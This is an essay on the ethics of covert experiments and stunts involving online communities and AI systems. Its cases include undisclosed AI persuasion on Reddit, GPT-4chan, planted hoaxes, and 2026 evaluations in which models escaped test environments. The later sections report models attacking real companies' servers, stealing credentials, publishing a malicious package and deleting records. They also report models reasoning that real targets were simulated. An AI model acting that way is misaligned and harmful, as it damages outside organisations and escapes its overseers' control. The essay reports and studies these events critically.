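Both teams had an ethics board review their work, but the reviews protected no one. Minnesota's board gave its view months after the maintainers had received the patches. The conference committee later read the paperwork and concluded that the researchers had told the board too little about the experiment. The board also considered only whether the experiment involved human subjects, the narrow question that the Menlo Report had set aside.

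Zurich's committee did better but had no more effect. According to the university, it told the researchers that their project was "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Most of the later criticism concerns the last two recommendations. But the advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling anyone on the forum. The moderators also accuse them of switching to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

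Approval from an outside reviewer strengthens the case for a covert test only if the reviewer saw the full plan, could have stopped it, and reviewed it again when it changed. A tester who says "the ethics board approved it" should be able to show what the board read and how it replied.

Researchers who don't deceive anyone get approval much more easily. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) also involved sending patches to Linux developers and reported how they responded. The researchers' ethics committee waived a review because the study wouldn't deceive the developers, who received fixes for 32 possible problems.

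### Real attackers ask nobody

The best argument for covert tests is that real attackers don't ask for permission. A spy trying to plant a vulnerability in Linux will use a false name, and someone running propaganda accounts won't tell the moderators first. A test that people expect may measure only how well they perform when they are alert. One reader argued in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that the University of Minnesota's patches could have come from someone who never confessed, and that probably nobody would have spotted them.

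*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in the summer of 2026 an AI model trying to solve a security challenge went out of bounds and tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. Maintainers would benefit from good evidence about how often such attempts would succeed.

Findings from recruited volunteers may also fail to carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this has happened with persuasion, because AI systems beat expert humans in studies but there is little sign of similar effects elsewhere. If this is right, researchers who run only laboratory studies will keep misjudging the size of the danger.

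There is a strong argument for surprise, but it requires only that the person under test not know which message is the test. Somebody else can know. An LWN reader compared the Minnesota study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to their own staff. Another reader answered that a senior person has approved those emails, and that employees have usually agreed to terms of use that allow monitoring. The Minnesota team could have told two senior maintainers, who would have kept the secret and caught any bad patch that slipped through. A real attacker wouldn't have told them, but telling them wouldn't have changed how the reviewers behaved.

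### Tests that asked first

In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI ran a test of this kind to find out whether papers written entirely by its AI system could pass peer review. With the organizers' prior agreement, it submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as arranged with the organizers. Three papers, like the three patches, are too few to give a success rate, but Sakana got its answer without a breach of trust, and the organizers had nothing to clean up afterwards.

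OpenAI also studied persuasion using material from r/changemyview, the forum the Zurich team used. According to Retraction Watch, it tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The moderators cited this as the better approach. An offline test can't show whether the original poster would have been persuaded. Members hadn't individually agreed to this study either, although OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to use its content for training. But no member had to argue with a machine or was led to confide in one posing as a survivor.

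Later experiments with recruited participants answered more of the Zurich team's question than its own data could, because they compared AI with human experts who were trying to win, a comparison the Zurich study lacked. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In one experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

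Everyone in those conversations had sat down to discuss an issue, so the results may not apply to someone who meets a bot by accident. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) addresses much of this concern. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

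Kalla's result supports the complaint that ordinary studies overstate the danger. It also shows that researchers can study covert persuasion over two months with recruited participants and a control group. The study used a private chatbot, so it doesn't establish what bots could do on a public forum like Reddit. But it greatly weakens the argument that researchers had to deceive an unsuspecting community to learn about covert persuasion.

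### Would a warning have spoiled the result?

The Zurich researchers were probably right that labeling each comment would have changed what they measured. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everybody debated with an AI but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. But people don't always notice a label. In a German experiment described in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026), only about 42% of the people who read a labeled text recalled that it had named a source.

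A general notice reveals less than a label on every comment. The moderators could have pinned a message saying that researchers might use AI to run some accounts over the next six months, and offering a way to opt out. Suppose that without the notice, AI comments would win deltas 12% of the time and comments by recruited humans 4%. If the notice made everybody harder to persuade and cut both rates by a third, to 8% and 2.7%, the AI would still be three times as successful. The researchers could still make that comparison, although they wouldn't learn the exact rates without a notice.

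The notice would distort the results more if it made people suspicious of the AI comments in particular. The AI's rate might then drop to 6% while the human rate stayed at 4%, and the researchers would underestimate the effect of an undisclosed bot. They could check for this by asking readers afterwards to guess which comments the AI wrote. If the guesses were no better than chance, readers were probably equally suspicious of both sets of comments.

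A long testing window would help in code review. If maintainers agreed in January to receive a few flawed patches sometime that year, their extra vigilance would probably have faded by September.

Some studies can't usefully warn people in advance, and the researchers usually promise to debrief them afterwards. Debriefing can work when researchers know who took part. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for conspiracy theories with some of the 3,996 participants. Many of them came to believe the theories more, and later corrections reversed the effect. On a public forum, however, hundreds of people may read a fake survivor's comment without replying, and researchers can't find them all to tell them it was false.

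### Who can say yes for a community

If the Zurich team had sought consent first, it would have had to decide whom to ask. Reddit owns the site, volunteer moderators run the forum, and the members post there. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022), a short paper about research on open-source projects, asks whether every individual has to agree or a few can represent the group.

Reddit could have waived its rule against misleading impersonation. The moderators could have lifted the ban on AI comments, and they say they're happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. But neither could consent on behalf of an assault survivor to an intimate exchange with a machine posing as another survivor. For a test with mild content, the moderators' permission, a pinned notice and an opt-out seem enough. If a test draws on people's trauma or profiles them individually, the researchers should ask those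 people for consent.

The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* allow anyone to study the public code and mailing lists, but they now require researchers to get explicit agreement from each developer they experiment on. Ordinary patches need no special permission because developers "have already consented to receiving good faith contributions", but that consent doesn't cover intentionally flawed patches. Requiring each developer's agreement is stricter than the rule for a phishing test, where one manager can agree for a whole office. Developers can still agree to a surprise test, but only for themselves, so senior maintainers can no longer consent on everyone's behalf.

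Getting everyone's consent is hard in a large project. For *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software sustainability* (2023), the researchers got consent from a project leader, put a prominent notice on the project's page and reported results only for whole projects. The largest project had more than 1,200 contributors over its history. This approach is sensible for counting things people have already done in public, but a leader's consent would be weak justification for deceiving the contributors.

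The Zurich team apparently didn't ask the moderators because it expected them to refuse, which is understandable but a poor excuse. One reader of Retraction Watch wrote that "They will say no" is never an acceptable reason to skip consent. The reader drew on the ethicist Sissela Bok's argument that a society can agree to secret war plans in general without seeing any particular plan. Researchers could similarly ask members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for a study, without saying when or by whom. The reader suspected that most members would refuse.

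An online community's refusal to be experimented on deserves more weight than a company's refusal to let researchers test its suspect hiring chatbot, because the community's members are mainly protecting themselves. Researchers can also recruit other people if a community refuses.

### A false message on Petrov Day

In 2020, members of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, argued over a much smaller deception. The site marks Petrov Day every September 26 to honor Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. That year the organizers emailed 270 users personal codes that could take down the site's front page for 24 hours. In the email, which *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* reproduces, they said they trusted the recipients not to use the codes.

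Someone then created an account with an official-sounding name and messaged several of these users. The message claimed that the recipients were among 30 users chosen for a second stage, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. One user believed it and entered his codes, which took down the front page.

The sender admitted the trick, apologized to the user and claimed that phishing often succeeds more than 80% of the time, so most people would have fallen for it. Other members asked for a source and didn't get a convincing one. Some thought the trick had improved the event, because Petrov had also faced a false message that demanded quick action. One of the people running the site said he had lost a good amount of trust in the community. A member estimated the damage at $3,000, based on what users would have paid to avoid the outage,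 while another wouldn't have paid a dollar.

The sender had no permission and explained the purpose only afterwards, but the harm was slight and temporary, and the trick exposed a weakness in the exercise. The sender could have shown the same thing more gently by asking users to reply with their codes and passing the replies to the organizers while the site stayed up.

The organizers had also involved people without their consent. Recipients hadn't asked for the codes, and the user who fell for the trick had thought the whole thing was a game. One member objected that administrators had no right to decide unilaterally that someone was now playing a game with their reputation. The organizers changed the rules in later years. According to the *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (2024), only the 300 or so people who had opted in could lose their front page that year.

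## Public stunts and hoaxes aimed at AI systems

Stunts aimed at AI systems usually affect people who never agreed to take part, because the public reads what the systems write. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and invited everyone to talk to it so that it could learn from them. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that pranksters, many from 4chan and a similar board called 8chan, started the offensive conversations. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reported that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets in the short time it was public, some of them praising Hitler. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) lists tweets attacking Jewish and Black people, and a sexual insult that named the game developer Zoë Quinn.

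### Did Tay's attackers test it?

Some facts favor calling the attack a test. Unlike Morris, whose worm entered machines without permission, the attackers were allowed to talk to Tay. They also found a weakness that Microsoft had missed. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", but admitted a "critical oversight" despite filtering and stress tests, and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

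But it seems better to say that trolls attacked Tay and that Microsoft did the work of drawing a lesson from the attack. There is no sign that the attackers kept records, warned the company or stopped once a few tweets had proved the point. Competent companies learn something from any attack, so if a useful lesson were enough to make an attack a test, nearly every attack would count as one.

That doesn't clear Microsoft of responsibility. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that software which keeps learning from the public always has this kind of weakness, so its developers should expect it. They think people should have checked Tay's tweets during the first 24 hours, which would have kept the abuse from the public and denied the attackers an audience. At ten seconds a tweet, checking 93,000 tweets would take about 258 hours, or 32 eight-hour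 shifts. Microsoft could have afforded that or let Tay post less.

### Thirty thousand posts from GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built GPT-4chan with at least some research in mind. According to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022), he took an openly available language model and trained it further on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for racism and antisemitism. He then let bots running the model post on the board without telling its users. The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale* reports that they wrote over 15,000 replies in one day, more than 10% of the board's posts. After a second day, the total exceeded 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads, about 17 times as many posts as the Zurich team later made on Reddit.

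The fullest account, by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), is critical of Kilcher but includes his side. Messages on the project's public chat server show that Kilcher first planned a paper on whether the bots could pass as people, but later dropped the plan. Kurenkov found no written discussion of possible harms there, though people may have discussed them by voice. After the video about the bots came out in June 2022, Kilcher called the project a "prank", whereas people who defend a stunt usually recast a joke as research. He also tweeted that AI ethics people were just mad that he had "Rick rolled" them, a reference to an old internet prank.

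Kilcher made one research claim, that GPT-4chan was more truthful than OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a standard benchmark. Kurenkov explains that this means little because these models all did worse than random guessing on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, which target common misconceptions that models pick up from the web. Suppose guessing scores 25% and a model that has learned popular myths scores 20%. If further training makes the model forget some of the myths and answer more randomly, its score rises towards 25% even though it has learned nothing true. Kilcher replied that he had meant to show that the benchmark was flawed, but this looks like an after-the-fact justification, since Kurenkov couldn't find anywhere he had said so before.

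Kilcher's main defense was that people on /pol/ expect bots and vile language, and that nobody had identified a concrete harm. He said the only effect on users was that they wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was posting in every thread. The defense has some merit, since a regular reader of /pol/ was less likely to be shocked than a member of r/changemyview. But expecting bots isn't the same as agreeing to an experiment, and Kurenkov argues that the posts reinforced the board's hatred, if only slightly. The lack of a documented victim is also weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because few people could trace a worsened opinion to one bot.

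Releasing the model also exposed people outside 4chan. Users downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, cut off access, and others shared copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the site then had no way to restrict who could download a model. He could still have asked researchers to email him for it, as he did for the logs of the bots' conversations. The model's documentation strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits, although Kilcher had already done roughly that. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher who criticized the project, received transphobic and hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

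Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and 360 people had signed it by early July 2022. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but saw none for deploying this one. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but thought a letter condemning one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports.

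The signatories were right to distinguish training the model from posting its output. The posting produced little evidence, even on Kilcher's original question, because users spotted the bots largely by how often they posted, which left it unclear whether the text itself was convincing. Volunteers reading a mix of human and generated posts could have answered that question without anyone flooding a forum.

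### An eye disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had a clearer purpose and used much milder material. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", an invented eye condition caused by screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model. She says the team consulted physicians, patients and others to make the experiment as harmless as possible.

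The team labeled the hoax clearly. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgments thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper states that it is entirely made up. This admission was public from the start, so nobody can accuse Osmanovic Thunström of inventing an excuse later.

People who asked chatbots about bixonimania didn't see the label. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024, in which Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, which few patients would have asked. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania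 after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light glasses. A person with sore eyes would therefore usually have got sensible suggestions before hearing about the fake disease.

The experiment also provides less evidence about training than its purpose suggests. *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* (Reuther, 2026) reports that the answers appeared within weeks. Developers usually take much longer than that to train and release a model, so some of the chatbots had probably found the pages by searching the web. The result is equally bad for a patient, but a developer would need to fix the search rather than the training data.

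The hoax also got past researchers. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited bixonimania as if it were real. In March 2026, sixteen months after publication, the journal retracted the paper over three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the authors disagree with the decision. They are partly responsible, since anyone who read the preprint would have seen that it was a joke, and the editor also objected to two other references. But the 250 patients had done nothing careless, and the study they took part in no longer counts. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation also made chatbots treat the disease as more credible.

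The preprint server has since taken both papers down, and Reuther asks whether the authors should have left them online. Deleting a fake paper keeps new readers from finding it, but anyone who follows an old citation won't learn that the paper was fake. Replacing the false text with a notice at the same address would serve both groups better. Copies can survive either way. Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) describes a withdrawn preprint with fake references that turned up again, under review at a journal of tropical insects.

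*Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI and genetics research, proposes a safer way to plant test falsehoods. A consortium of curators, editors and integrity researchers would release a few fabricated claims, normally in segregated settings, and track how far they spread. Each claim would carry a hidden identifier so the consortium could retrieve it. Independent overseers could stop the test, and the consortium would have to reveal the fakes by a fixed date. Osmanovic Thunström's team consulted people, but she doesn't mention an end date for the experiment or anyone with the power to stop it. In Sakana AI's test of peer review, reviewers could decline any paper that might be AI-written, and the test ended with the withdrawal of its papers, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026).

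### The BBC's hot dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his own website that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The others in the ranking were either imaginary or colleagues who had agreed to appear, and hardly anyone would act on the claim. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating it, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

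Germain explained his choices in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A search specialist had told him that companies were planting claims in this way, and he found live examples involving health products and financial advice. He thought that declaring himself the best technology reporter might be unethical, so he looked for something dumber that would also attract readers. He contacted Google and OpenAI, who said they knew about the problem and were working on it, and he explained the whole trick on the BBC's website within weeks of the tip. Like Kilcher, he wanted attention, but he could get it without deceiving anyone about anything important.

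The test is limited evidence because its subject is so obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page can easily dominate the results. A false claim about diabetes would have to compete with thousands of good pages. Germain himself thinks chatbots are reliable on common knowledge but much less reliable on narrow questions such as product recommendations. His other examples matter more because they concern subjects where people can lose money or get hurt.

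Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried and failed to take Germain's title with her own article. Germain thinks she failed mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC's article said it was false. If he is right, exposing a hoax can strengthen it. He had written a second fake article, about traffic officers who were brilliant at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI summary still presented them as real. A joke about imaginary officers is unlikely to hurt anyone, but he had already made his point and could have put a correction at the top of the page.

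### When a company says critics manipulated its model

Companies sometimes accuse critics of staging a failure. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss parts of a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, which had submitted examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI wrote in the filing that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). It said that getting the examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" and deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. It also complained that the Times had to feed in portions of the articles it wanted (Newser, *OpenAI Claims NYT Paid Someone to Hack It*).

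OpenAI was stretching the word when it accused the New York Times of having "hacked" ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI didn't accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, and that the Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products. In March the Times added that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to get the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). OpenAI also conceded that there was a bug and promised to address it, so it was accusing the Times of misconduct for finding a flaw it acknowledged.

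The number of attempts matters for only one of the points in dispute. To show that GPT-4 had memorized articles, the Times needed only a few long, exact passages. A model can't produce several paragraphs of a particular article by luck, even in 50,000 tries, and the opening sentences in the prompt don't account for paragraphs that weren't in it. OpenAI also argued that nobody uses ChatGPT as a substitute for a subscription. To answer that, the Times would need to know what happens when ordinary readers ask ordinary questions. Kowatek's *OpenAI accuses NYT of hacking ChatGPT to set up copyright suit* gives the number of examples as 100. If those took 30,000 attempts, the success rate was one in 300, or possibly higher if the Times submitted only its best examples.

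Elon Musk made a similar accusation in November 2025, after users posted flattering answers about him from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. One answer rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk wrote on X that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting" into the praise. That could be true of any one screenshot, since a user can ask for flattery and crop out the request.

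Anyone with an account could have tested Musk's claim that adversarial prompting caused Grok to praise him. They could have asked in a fresh conversation whether Musk or a certain athlete is fitter, repeated the question 50 times with the order of the names varied, and then done the same with another company's chief executive in Musk's place. If Grok favored Musk 40 times and the other executive twice, adversarial prompting would be a poor explanation. If it favored Musk only when users asked for praise, Musk would have a good case. xAI could have settled the matter faster, because it had access to the full conversations and could have published the prompts with the users' consent.

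Even a contrived prompt can reveal a serious flaw. A criminal who wants a dangerous recipe can have a program try 10,000 prompts, so a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts may still be too weak. But a voter asking about a politician will probably ask once, in plain words. Testers should therefore imitate the people their claims are about, and a company that dismisses a result as "adversarial" should explain why nobody with a motive would make the same effort.

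### How to report a fair demonstration

One genuine output can disprove a company's claim that its model never does something, but it can't show how often the model does it, whether a rival is better or whether the flaw survived the last update. Selection makes the frequency even harder to judge. If a chatbot produces a shocking answer once in 200 attempts, someone who tries 400 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰) of getting at least one. Even without repeated attempts, if 10,000 people each ask once and the chance is one in 2,000, about five will get a shocking answer, and their screenshots will be the ones that spread.

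Suppose a tester believes that a bank's chatbot recommends more expensive loans to customers who mention a divorce. A fair report would give the exact wording of the questions, the dates, the version of the chatbot if known, whether it could search the web, and every attempt, including those that showed nothing unusual. It would include the same questions without the divorce, and state whether the tester wrote the questions beforehand or kept adjusting them until the bias appeared. Adjusting is a good way to find a flaw, but the tester should then measure how often the flaw occurs in a new set of attempts.

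If the chatbot recommends the expensive loan in 3 of 20 conversations that mention a divorce, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. If it does so in 30 of 200, the range narrows to about 10% to 21%. And if it recommends the loan in only 4 of 200 conversations that don't mention a divorce, the bank can't reasonably attribute the difference to chance. The bank can rerun the questions, and so can a journalist who doubts the tester. The public report should omit the wording of any working jailbreak.

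A tester who plants a falsehood should also publish a list of every page that carried it and the date of each correction. Asking the chatbots again a month later would help, because someone may still be getting the false answer.

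## Authorized AI tests that broke into outsiders' systems

A developer can authorize an attack on its own test range, but not on a stranger's servers. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their models had moved from attacking test ranges to attacking strangers' servers during professional tests. The companies had planned and approved the tests, and nobody involved was trolling, but the owners of the servers had not consented.

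The tests measured how well a model can hack. Developers want to know this before they release the model so that they can choose suitable safeguards. They usually switch off some existing safeguards for the test, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack. In a common format called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The machine is supposed to be one set up for the test on a closed network.

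### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how three Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations. All three were playing capture the flag in test environments built by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Its instructions set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

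In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. As with the Morris worm, nobody had chosen these machines. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

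In the sixth run, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed one on July 21. It began its review and stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, had identified the three incidents by July 24, and notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. The two organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything. The earliest intrusions dated from April, so at least one organization had gone about three months without a warning. An Irregular spokesperson praised Anthropic's transparency and said the company was still investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

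Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is a small risk for a single test, but a developer that runs 100,000 tests should expect a few intrusions. The count was also incomplete, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*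 (2026).

### How three models responded to signs that a target was real

The models wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so Anthropic could compare what each model wrote about its target with what it did next.

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real. In two of the four runs, it added that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
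| Mythos 5 | Publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Published the package and used stolen credentials |
| Internal research model | The internet it could reach was a replica; later, the target was real | Stopped |

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to its own faulty setup. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

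Researchers had meanwhile rerun the models from partway through the transcripts, after editing the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had looked like the best behaved of the three, kept attacking in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

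Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. A list of permitted targets, which human testers normally get before they start, might therefore have prevented the incident that Anthropic considered the most harmful in July.

Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in this behavior, meaning that they had not acted as well-designed models should. It found that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it considered biased reasoning, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond solving the exercise. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because models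 that call such an exercise a simulation are correct.

This was Anthropic's assessment of its own product, but the company also signed an agreement with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Although Anthropic chose METR, those terms give METR a good chance of finding something the company missed.

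### Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI's models did more damage. In July 2026 the company was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. Agents running on the two models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

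In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents had run code on 41 server instances behind Hugging Face's live dataset service. They took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it to launch parts of the attack. They stored stolen material in a user's account on another service. That user's password or key had been exposed on the internet, but this didn't give anyone permission to use the account.

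Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, according to a letter that state attorneys general later sent to OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI emphasized that the incident hadn't affected its own customers' data, but that assurance didn't cover Hugging Face's customers, who were third parties to the test.

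The order of events, mostly from OpenAI's report, shows how long the company took to connect the attack to its own test.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of an internal system and shuts the system down |
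| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making some repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI links them to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
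| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it still didn't know which model was behind it, according to a passage quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. OpenAI first said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Even then, OpenAI had to compare stolen credentials with Hugging Face before it could be fairly sure that both companies were investigating the same incident.

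OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June alert. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to independently assess how its models had behaved.

### The states turn to consumer law

On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, accusing the company of releasing a model "without reasonable controls or oversight" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They suggested that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it was able to run one responsibly.

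Alabama, one of the 15, followed with a subpoena. The consumer division of the Office of the Alabama Attorney General issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) as part of an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. California hadn't signed the letter, but it opened its own investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

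California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

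California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state complained that OpenAI had answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

The state still has to prove these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general.

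The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not a computer intrusion statute. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could still use it to argue that OpenAI broke another law, perhaps one on hacking. But the main accusations concern misleading promises and a danger to the public.

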